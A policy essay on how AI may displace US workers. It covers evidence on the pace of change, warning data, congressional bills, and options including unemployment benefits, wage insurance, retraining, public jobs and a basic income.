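Others expect much faster change. Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to 20%. One argument is that AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps on their own, need less reorganisation than earlier software because they can work from the same emails and files as the employees they replace. Another is that AI improves much faster than computers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which the best score rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. The Census figure for adoption is also 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

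So far, the slower view fits the evidence better. Capabilities have improved enormously since 2022, while employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs has barely changed, so something other than capability must be holding companies back. But capable agents are recent, and most studies end in mid-2026 or earlier. There are also signs that the effects are spreading. In August, Goldman called them "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services as well as technology.

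Several measurements would help to separate the two views:

| What to measure | If organisations set the pace | If AI's capabilities set the pace | So far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is affected | New entrants, for many years | Experienced workers soon afterwards | Mostly people aged 22 to 25 |
| How jobs go | Employers hire less | Employers also lay people off | Mostly less hiring |
| How companies use AI | For a few tasks at a time | For whole jobs | Mostly for a few tasks |
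| Time from a new model to a change in hiring | Years | Months | Unknown |

The last row would be the most informative, because it measures the delay that the two sides disagree about. To estimate it, researchers need to know when each company began using AI for a particular kind of work, and how its hiring then changed compared with similar companies. They should include new companies, which have no old processes to reorganise. If agents make reorganisation unnecessary, established companies should change their hiring almost as quickly as new ones.

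Displacement could also be sudden even if adoption is slow. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for economic downturns. A company might spend three good years learning to run its accounts department with half the staff, then dismiss the other half in the first month of a recession. During those three years, nobody could tell from the unemployment rate that the layoffs were coming. One in 11 US workers is more than 14 million people, and they would be looking for work in a recession, when it is hardest to find.

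The speed at which workers are displaced matters as much as the total number. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending partly on the pace of automation. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. Spread over ten years, 11 million is about 92,000 people a month. Over three years, it would be about 306,000 a month, and a retraining system built for the slower pace would have places for fewer than a third of them.

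Losing a job to AI can have lasting effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are affected most. So although young people have suffered most from the fall in hiring, layoffs may harm older workers more.

### How could a government see a shock coming?

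Four kinds of data could give a government some warning, and each has a different weakness.

**Usage data from AI developers** could show disruption first, because employers try a tool before they change their staffing. Anthropic publishes figures on which tasks people give its models and whether they hand over the whole task. A sharp rise in companies handing over complete accounting tasks, for example, would be a reason to watch accountants' jobs. But developers choose what to publish, and they may not want to publicize job losses. They also can't see how a company uses an open-weight model on its own computers.

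**Job postings** show when employers want fewer new staff. The Burning Glass and RAISE US report found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. But postings are becoming less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

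Payroll records show actual hiring, and companies like ADP have them within weeks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, with monthly updates planned for the main results. Fortune reports that it covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. This is probably the best warning system available, but it depends on data from one private company, whose customers are larger than the average employer.

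Layoff notices come late but cover the most urgent cases. US law makes larger employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a government could require them to say whether AI was a reason. The answers would have the same problem as press releases, since the employer decides whether AI counts as a reason. The notices would also miss small layoffs and any jobs that employers leave unfilled.

Government data are not yet good enough to replace other sources. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, finds federal labour statistics fragmented, often late and hard to link. Surveys typically record only whether a company uses AI, and don't connect that to what happens to its workers. Officials would probably learn more from linking the Census survey to payroll or tax records than from a new count of layoffs. Researchers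 could then follow hiring at a company before and after it adopts AI, though they would still have to account for companies choosing when to adopt it.

The choice of data affects policy. For example, a benefit that starts only when the unemployment rate jumps might not help graduates who can't get a first job while everyone else stays employed.

### The bills in Congress

Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's effects on work. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 GovAI brief, Mittal and Manning find that the bills mainly aim to provide better data and more training. They question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs.

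That doubt applies most clearly to the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs*, the bill would require public companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the layoffs, new hires, retraining and unfilled positions that are "substantially" due to AI. The department would publish the results.

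Counting unfilled positions improves on existing layoff counts. But a company would have to decide whether it would have replaced a retired translator if AI did not exist, and a manager may not know. Private companies would be exempt at first, although Workplace Privacy Report (2025) notes that officials could later include some of them. The companies' reports might therefore be most useful for spotting sudden changes at large employers, and much less useful for estimating the total number of jobs lost to AI.

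The AI DATA Act is a more promising approach. The Democrat Mark Kelly introduced it in June 2026 with the Republicans Jim Banks and Todd Young. It would improve the government's own measurement of AI's effects on work and give a firm legal basis to existing labour surveys. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) describes these surveys as vulnerable because Congress has never expressly authorised them. Statisticians could then look for AI's effects in data on all kinds of employers, without asking each one to judge its own motives.

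A third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would create a research hub and encourage companies to share data voluntarily, according to *Bipartisan Senate Package and State Bills* (2026), an AI-written Machine Herald news article. This could give officials usage data that no survey collects, but companies could withhold data they want to hide.

None of these bills appears to have become law. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* page still listed Hawley and Warner's bill as in committee at the start of September 2026, and the Senate sent the AI DATA Act to the same committee. A House version of Hawley and Warner's bill followed in June. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

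Congress has made more progress through the budget. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reports that a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget called on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". In the spring, Warner, Hawley and seven other senators wrote to the bureau and two other agencies to press for better data. The agencies could add more detailed questions to existing surveys without waiting for any of the bills to pass.

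## How can policy protect workers who lose their jobs?

Cash benefits that start automatically are the most dependable protection for displaced workers, because a government can pay them without first working out why a job disappeared. Wage insurance looks promising but has a short track record, and retraining has often had disappointing results. Nearly all of these measures help only people who had a job and lost it, but AI has so far mainly hurt young people whom employers never hired.

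### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wage for a limited time after a layoff. In the United States, each state runs its own scheme under federal rules and funds it mainly through a payroll tax on employers. A claimant usually needs about a year of past earnings and must be looking for work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. The Service also reports that a second programme, Extended Benefits, can add 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment is high.

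Some states pay far less in unemployment benefits than others. Florida has long paid at most $275 a week, for as few as 12 weeks. A bookkeeper there who had earned $60,000 a year might get $3,300 in all, less than three weeks of their old salary.

In October 2026, four Democratic senators led by Ron Wyden proposed national minimums for unemployment benefits in the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). Every state would have to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter. States could cap it, but at no less than two-thirds of their average wage. The bookkeeper earned $15,000 a quarter, so the benefit would be $865 a week, or $22,500 over 26 weeks. In a state with an average wage of $1,400 a week, the cap could be as low as $933, which is still above the bookkeeper's benefit. Under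 that cap, a lawyer who earned $200,000 a year would receive only about a quarter of their old salary. The cap matters because AI can do parts of many well-paid office jobs.

States would have until January 2028 to meet these standards, so the minimums might not help anyone who loses a job in 2027.

More generous benefits can also delay people's return to work. The economists Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found that claimants went back to work sooner after Missouri suddenly cut the maximum duration by 16 weeks in 2011. Supporters reply that extra time helps people find a job that suits them, and that benefits help the wider economy. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* puts the gain at $1.90 of growth for each dollar of benefits in a recession, when people have cut their spending. NELP is an advocacy group that has endorsed Wyden's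 bill. The gain would probably be smaller if AI displaced bookkeepers during a boom.

### What would start the extra weeks?

Wyden's bill would also make benefits last longer when unemployment is high. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that they could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as a doubling. It may be more than that, because in an earlier bill on which Wyden's builds, the 52 weeks came on top of the regular 26. Sen. Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out the earlier bill's steps:

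| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total weeks | Rise needed from 4.0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a point above its low of the past year | 13 | 39 | 0.5 points |
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 | 1.5 points |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 | 2.5 points |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 | 3.5 points |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 | 4.5 points |

Unemployment would have to more than double from November's 4.0% to reach 8.5%, putting about 7.5 million more people out of work. The country has seen such rates only during and after its worst recessions, most recently in 2020. The top step therefore protects against a collapse, but AI could displace many people over many years without triggering that step.

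The lower steps matter more for gradual displacement, but they could also be slow to take effect. The half-point trigger compares average unemployment over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the past year, which works well for a sudden recession. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would never set off that trigger and would take almost four years to climb from 4.0% to 5.5%. A state could also qualify when its own rate reached 5.5%, which would help if AI first cut jobs at one region's main employers.

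The bill's Transition Wages programme would give further support to workers displaced by technology while they learn new skills. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call article that gives a limit of two years. Both figures could be right if two years is the total, since 26 regular, 52 extended and 26 transition weeks add up to 104. A separate pilot scheme would help with tuition.

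The bill has no Republican sponsor. Democrats could reintroduce it in January, when they take control of both houses, but it would still need the president's signature. The Trump administration has instead proposed a rule that would make people claiming unemployment benefits do more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). Such a rule may push some people back to work faster when there are plenty of vacancies. But if AI has removed most bookkeeping jobs, a bookkeeper who spends the week applying for the few that remain has less time to learn something else.

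### Who should pay?

Employers' unemployment taxes usually rise when they lay people off, which gives them some reason not to. But AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that states often cap the increase, so a company that lays off a large share of its staff may not bear the full cost. Raising the cap would make it more expensive to replace people with software, but it would also hurt companies that lay people off because they have lost their customers.

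Several senators would rather tax the AI industry. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a companion bill that would put an excise tax on data centre operators, end some of their tax breaks and spend the excise revenue on helping workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports on a rival plan from Senator Mark Kelly, which had no co-sponsors when he introduced it in September. Kelly would finance a fund by taxing digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time, and would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. At $22,500 each, $30 billion would cover the whole benefit for about 1.3 million people like the bookkeeper, which is useful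 but much less than a large shock would require.

A tax on AI profits is attractive because it would raise more revenue if AI companies made large profits by replacing workers. But it might raise little if competition drove down the price of AI and the gains went to customers instead. Workers would still need benefits in that case, so it seems unwise to make payments depend on the tax's revenue.

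The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends improving the general unemployment system whatever happens with AI. It calls for higher and longer-lasting benefits, wider eligibility, better incentives for employers, delivery built around workers' needs, and stronger data systems. The institute is wary of a separate programme for AI, partly because Congress might not renew it. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) also argues for acting now despite uncertainty about the pace of job loss. This argument is persuasive for general benefits, which would help people in an ordinary recession even if AI displaced hardly anyone.

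Cash benefits also have to cover health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer. In an opinion column, Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to a programme for long-term unemployment. A laid-off worker can often keep the same insurance but must also pay the employer's share. Family cover through an employer cost an average of about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, so six months would take about $13,500 of the bookkeeper's $22,500. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* therefore argues for health benefits that people keep when they lose a job.

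### Funds run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions and other worker organisations run part of the unemployment system. Once the government had certified an organisation as genuine, the organisation could set up a fund that pays benefits, finds people jobs and arranges retraining. Workers could choose between such a fund and the state's, and their payroll contributions would go to the one they chose. Employers, workers and the federal government would all pay in.

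The plan is also meant to rebuild unions. Membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, and Hertel-Fernandez thinks workers need bargaining power as well as benefits. In a poll by the organisation that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against. But employers who oppose unions would have a strong reason to fight it, and unions would need to build offices and payment systems in places where they now have few members. It looks more like a reform for the next decade than a quick way to get money to people.

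Denmark already has a similar system. Danes can join an unemployment fund, usually one linked to a union, by paying a monthly fee, and the state covers much of the cost of benefits. A fund pays up to 90% of a member's previous wage for up to two years, but a monthly cap leaves middle and high earners with a much smaller share. Claimants have to look for work and take part in interviews, courses or work placements. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so the system protects workers' incomes more than their jobs.

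*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) compared displaced workers in seven European countries using the same method. Earnings fell least in Denmark and Sweden, and about three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find another job. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unemployment funds, because these countries also differ in taxes, schooling and the number of vacancies. Denmark has also long spent more than 1% of its national income on training, job placement and similar help, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. A country that copied the funds without this spending would probably achieve much less.

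### Workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme that Congress created in 1962, helped workers who lost their jobs because of imports or their employer's move abroad. A group of workers, their union or their employer would petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If it found that trade had, the workers could get free training, income support after their unemployment benefits ran out, and money towards searching for a job or relocating. The federal government paid for all of this from its budget.

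Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was tiny compared with the problem. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American regions that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per resident, and only 23 cents of that came from TAA. Most of the rest came from medical, retirement and disability programmes, which were not designed for displaced workers, and people who leave work on disability benefits may never return.

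The Economic Security Project cites three lessons that Jacob Leibenluft draws from this failure: aid for workers displaced by AI should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave people free to make their own choices. Another lesson is that a stand-alone programme can lapse. This one's authority expired and the department stopped considering new petitions in July 2022, so a factory worker displaced by imports today can't get help that was available five years ago. The Economic Policy Institute sees the same risk in a stand-alone programme for AI.

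### Wage insurance

If the bookkeeper's next job paid $45,000, wage insurance that covered half the $15,000 gap would add $7,500 a year, up to a cap.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) included wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A 52-year-old bookkeeper whose new job paid $15,000 a year less would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

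Wage insurance starts paying when someone finds a new job, whereas unemployment benefits stop, so it rewards people for going back to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested this in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* by comparing people who lost a job just before and just after 50, the minimum age for claiming. The two groups are otherwise very similar, but only the older one could claim straight away. In US Census Bureau employment records, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years. Eligible workers also earned more in total over the following years, largely because they spent less time out of work. Hyman and colleagues conclude that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

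This is strong evidence for workers aged about 50 who lost their jobs to trade, but it may not apply to a 30-year-old programmer. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, had less encouraging results. It offered randomly selected displaced workers 75% of any loss in earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Although this was more generous than the American scheme, it raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points and hardly reduced the use of unemployment benefits.

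The economist Robert Litan has argued for a broader scheme since 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed covering half of a displaced worker's wage loss, up to $10,000 a year, whatever the cause of the layoff. Payments would have ended two years after the layoff, so a worker who waited a year to take a job would have received only one year of support. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a plan aimed at disruption from AI and estimates its cost. As a rough guide, supporting a million workers with the bookkeeper's $15,000 loss would cost at most $15 billion over two years on the 2001 terms.

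Two of TAA's rules would poorly serve workers who lose their jobs to AI. AI threatens many well-paid jobs, but the $50,000 limit would exclude an analyst whose pay falls from $120,000 to $80,000. The age limit would exclude most of the workforce. Removing both limits would cost more but reach far more of the people at risk. Even without them, wage insurance would help only people who find new jobs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when vacancies are scarce. Longer unemployment benefits would be more useful then, and wage insurance would become valuable as hiring recovered.

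### Does retraining work?

Retraining is politically popular because it promises people a new career instead of a benefit cheque, but trials of retraining give less reason for confidence than its popularity suggests. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* puts retraining first and calls skills the "most powerful defense against technological disruption".

One of the largest studies looked at the Workforce Investment Act, then the main US federal law on job training. Between 2011 and 2013, the research firm Mathematica randomly divided jobseekers in 28 areas into three groups. One group could use basic services such as job listings, another could also get personal help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for training. After 30 months, personal help had raised earnings, but access to training money had added little or nothing. This may be partly because many people without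 the money found another way to pay for a course. Thirty months may also be too short to see the benefits of training, because people earn less while they study.

Studies of TAA disagree. Mathematica's 2012 evaluation compared participants with similar jobseekers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years later, participants were earning about $3,300 less per year, and the evaluation estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. But people who chose TAA may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the evaluation couldn't measure.

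*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoids much of this problem. Some officials approved petitions more readily than others, and which official a group of workers got was largely luck. Workers whose petitions succeeded because of this luck earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those whose petitions failed, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. This suggests that retraining with income support can help displaced workers substantially but not permanently. It also shows why a short evaluation can be misleading.

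The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for particular jobs that local employers want to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Katz and colleagues, reviews randomised trials and reports that earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes choose applicants carefully and work closely with employers. Most of their students were low-paid workers hoping to move up, so it isn't clear that a laid-off 52-year-old bookkeeper would gain as much. The programmes also depend on employers having vacancies, and if they expanded tenfold, ten times as many graduates would compete for those jobs.

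GovAI asks whether training schemes can grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive sooner or are worse than those of past technologies. Workers may also be trained for jobs that AI can do a year later. Retraining can still help, but these problems are reasons not to make income support depend on it.

The evidence also helps in judging the bills before Congress. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a national fund for retraining and portable training accounts, according to HRCI's *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced* (2026). A portable account lets workers choose their own course and take the money from job to job. An account alone resembles the training money that added little in Mathematica's trial. It would probably help more if the worker also had an adviser who knew which local employers were hiring.

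### Should workers have to prove that AI was the cause?

Wyden's Transition Wages are for people displaced by technology, so someone has to decide whether technology caused each worker's job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), officials had to make a simpler judgment about trade. They could look at import figures or see that a factory had moved to Mexico, but they still had to investigate each case.

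Even the employer often can't tell whether AI caused a job loss. Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI system, loses a large client in the same month and dismisses ten bookkeepers. The firm might have kept six of them without AI, but nobody can say which six. A rival that never bought AI might also dismiss staff because it can't match the first firm's prices. Those workers also lost their jobs because of AI, but their own company's records wouldn't show it.

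Employers would be less honest about why they dismissed workers if money depended on the answer. If an employer had to pay more when AI was the cause, it would blame falling sales. If the government paid and the employer owed nothing, a sympathetic manager might blame AI for every dismissal.

There are still arguments for testing whether AI caused a job loss. Aid for a smaller group costs less, and voters may be more willing to tax AI companies to help people displaced by AI. Someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may also need a longer training course than someone whose restaurant closed. Canada tied aid to a cause in its *Support for workers impacted by tariffs* (2025), but job losses are easier to trace to tariffs than to AI because tariffs have a start date and officials know which products they cover.

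Officials would do better to base eligibility for the longer support on the worker's prospects than on the employer's reasons for the layoff. They could offer it to anyone whose occupation had shrunk by, say, 10% in the region over two years, and to anyone still out of work after six months. Some people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI would qualify, but they would have the same difficulty finding work. Basic unemployment benefits and wage insurance need no such test.

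### Slowing replacement down

A government can also give workers more time before they lose their jobs. Federal law requires 60 days' notice for large layoffs, which is worth about $9,900 in pay to someone earning $60,000 a year. New Jersey requires 90 days from larger employers, plus severance of a week's wages for each year of service. A worker on that salary would get about $11,500 after ten years. Notice costs taxpayers little and lets people start looking for work while they still have a salary, but it delays a layoff by only weeks or months.

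Unions can bargain for more protection. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won an agreement that studios can't require them to use AI, and that AI can't take a writer's credit. That year, the union for Las Vegas hotel workers won advance notice of new technology and, for workers whose jobs it eliminates, $2,000 in severance per year of service. The writers gained some control over how studios use AI, while the hotels can still automate if they give notice and pay severance. Both deals cover only the employers that signed them, and nine in ten American workers have no union.

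Governments can also pay companies to keep their staff. Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some people, and public funds replace part of the lost wages. Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme helped limit unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis, and Wyden's bill would require every state to run a version. Under a new Canadian scheme, employers that keep staff on reduced hours while training them can get up to C$1,000 per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Opens a Retraining Program to Help Firms Retain Workers* (2026). Canada designed the scheme for companies under pressure from tariffs and changing markets.

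Short-time work suits a temporary fall in orders, because the company will need its workers again. It works poorly when jobs are permanently replaced, unless the workers use the time to learn to do something else. Retention payments can also be poor value. If a company receives C$1,000 for each of its 100 workers but would otherwise have dismissed only five of them, taxpayers spend C$20,000 for every job saved.

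Rules that require a human operator go further. California's legislature twice passed bills to keep a trained person inside self-driving heavy trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, while still letting human therapists use it for administrative work. Such a rule makes sense where a person makes the service safer. When its main purpose is to save jobs, customers pay for the protection indefinitely. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, officially for safety. The ban remains, although almost every other state has allowed self-service for decades. If a legislature wants to slow job losses with a rule like this, it should include an end date and use the time to train the workers.

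States have considered many other ideas, including a tax on New York businesses that automate jobs. Few have become law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*.

### People who were never hired

Most of these measures would not help the graduate who would once have become a junior bookkeeper.

| Measure | Bookkeeper who was laid off | Graduate who was never hired |
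| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance | Yes | No, because there are no past earnings |
| Wage insurance | Yes, after taking a worse job | No, because there is no old wage |
| Notice and severance | Yes | No |
| Retraining | Sometimes | Sometimes, if new entrants can join |
| Jobseeker's allowance | Only if other benefits are low | Yes |
| Public job or hiring subsidy | Yes | Yes |

Some job protections could make the graduate's position worse. If dismissing a bookkeeper requires a year's notice and a large severance payment, a company that expects AI to improve may not hire one. This would make people who already have jobs safer, but make it harder for others to find their first.

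Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that about 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024, and a similar number went from high school straight into the labour market. It also notes that people who fail to find work when they enter the labour market tend to earn less for years afterwards. Unemployment insurance rules exclude these new entrants and most of the 16.5 million self-employed, among them many freelance translators and designers.

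A jobseeker's allowance would fill part of this gap. The 2025 bill would have paid $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500, to unemployed people who can't get regular benefits, including those looking for their first job. If 500,000 of them claimed it in full, the federal government would spend $3.25 billion. Wyden's 2026 bill also includes an allowance. Such a payment is workable, since Denmark lets new graduates join an unemployment fund and claim benefits without having worked, at a lower rate and for up to a year.

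Public jobs could give unemployed workers experience, which an allowance doesn't. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would create federally backed jobs for the 2 million Americans in long-term unemployment (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Edwards would let people choose a public job, such as one in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme, instead of unemployment benefits. Kelly's bill would fund paid service that leads to careers that rely on human judgement and trust. These plans would help graduates most if the work taught skills that private employers want.

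Governments could also subsidize private employers to hire. During the 2009 recession, France cut payroll taxes for very small firms that hired low-paid workers, and Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019) found in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* that these firms then employed more people. A similar subsidy for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI might persuade an accounting firm to train a junior it could otherwise do without. But the junior would still have to compete with software that gets cheaper every year, and much of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. Governments should therefore test the subsidy on a small scale, in randomly chosen regions, before relying on it.

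## What if paid work shrinks for good?

If demand for human labour falls permanently, people will need an income that doesn't depend on having a job. Governments could pay everyone a regular sum, own company shares on the public's behalf, provide more free services, or spread the remaining work through shorter hours. An economy with very productive AI could afford much of this, but governments that rely on taxing wages would have to find the money elsewhere. Governments would also have to keep supporting people even when they no longer needed most people's work.

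Unemployment insurance and wage insurance are both designed for people who can find another job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports better benefits, but describes a system built for individual layoffs and recessions, not for a lasting change in the labour market. In a recession, a bookkeeper can wait for accounting firms to start hiring again. If the firms have automated the work, waiting doesn't help, and thousands of other bookkeepers are applying for the same other jobs. In the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, many people ran out of benefits before finding work, even though Congress had extended the payments, and their households then cut spending sharply. Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times, but a permanent extension would be closer to a pension than to insurance.

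### Will demand for human labour fall?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines couldn't do. AI might be different because it could learn the new work too. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every valuable task. Wages in the model settle at the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If computing can do a year of a translator's work for $2,000, no company will pay a translator much more than that. Labour's share of national income in the model falls towards zero.

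Total wages can rise even as their share of the economy falls. If the economy grew tenfold while the share going to wages fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would rise by two thirds. Some work may also stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show why it matters so much whether AI can do all essential tasks or only most of them. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). K is physical capital, such as computers, robots and buildings, and G combines human thinking (H) with AI. Income eventually goes to whatever is scarce:

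| What AI can do | What limits growth | Who gets the income in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with their work | Human work | Workers and owners of capital |
| Do some essential tasks alone | Human work on the other tasks | Workers and owners of capital, after a period in which AI's owners gain |
| Do every essential task | Computers, robots and other physical capital | Almost entirely the owners of capital |

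Suppose an appliance manual needs a translation and a safety check, and only a person can do the check. If AI makes translation almost free, companies may publish more manuals, which would make safety checkers scarce and well paid. If AI could do the check too, people would lose that advantage. But the model deliberately leaves out people's preferences. Some patients might pay for a human nurse even if a robot were just as skilled, which would keep some human work valuable.

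Most economists don't expect a sudden fall in paid work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, who gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even then, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. AI would cause about half of that fall, or 10 million lost jobs.

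Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the doubters in the survey expect businesses to adopt AI slowly. They also point out that power plants and data centres take years to build. These are good reasons to expect slow change, but weaker reasons to expect that paid work will never shrink. The economists also answered before March 2026, so their forecasts don't account for most of this year's advances in AI. A large permanent fall in paid work is far from certain, but likely enough that governments should know how they would respond.

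### Income without a job

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It would reach a graduate who was never hired as well as a bookkeeper who lost a job, and neither would have to prove that AI was the cause. Growiec and colleagues point out that adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The redistribution comes from the tax that pays for it. A lawyer who receives $12,000 but pays $20,000 more in tax is $8,000 worse off, while someone with no income gains the full $12,000.

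A fixed payment would also fall behind as the economy grew, so a government would have to keep raising it. A public ownership fund avoids this problem because its dividends grow with company profits. The government buys shares or requires companies to hand some over, then pays citizens part of the return. Alaska has done something similar with its oil wealth since 1982, and paid each resident $1,606 in 2019. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to make large companies transfer part of their market value to such a fund. They think people should not be able to sell their stakes, because sales could concentrate ownership again.

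The difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. A fund with $1 trillion in shares that paid out 4% a year would give each of 276 million American adults about $145 a year. To pay each of them $12,000 a year, it would need about $83 trillion. A fund could reach that size only if it started early and AI companies became enormously more valuable, so it looks like a useful supplement for now and a possible main source of income much later.

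Free public services, such as healthcare, housing or transport, protect people from rising prices. If data centres push up the price of land and electricity, a fixed cash payment buys less, but a tenant in a public flat still has somewhere to live. However, people who get a flat instead of cash can't choose to spend the money on something else. Services also have to be good enough that people want them. And a government that owns people's homes has more control over them.

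Shorter working hours would share out the work that remains. Suppose an office has 100 people working 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the human work needed from 4,000 hours to 3,200. The company could dismiss 20 people or put everyone on a 32-hour week. If it keeps weekly pay the same, the staff receive AI's savings as free time. But a competitor that dismisses 20 people has a wage bill 20% lower, so a company may hesitate to shorten the week at full pay unless its competitors must do the same. The policy works best for a moderate fall in demand for labour. If the office needed only 400 hours, employing everyone at full pay would mean paying ten times the old hourly wage.

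### What a large cash trial found

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund, ran the largest recent trial of a guaranteed income in the United States. It randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

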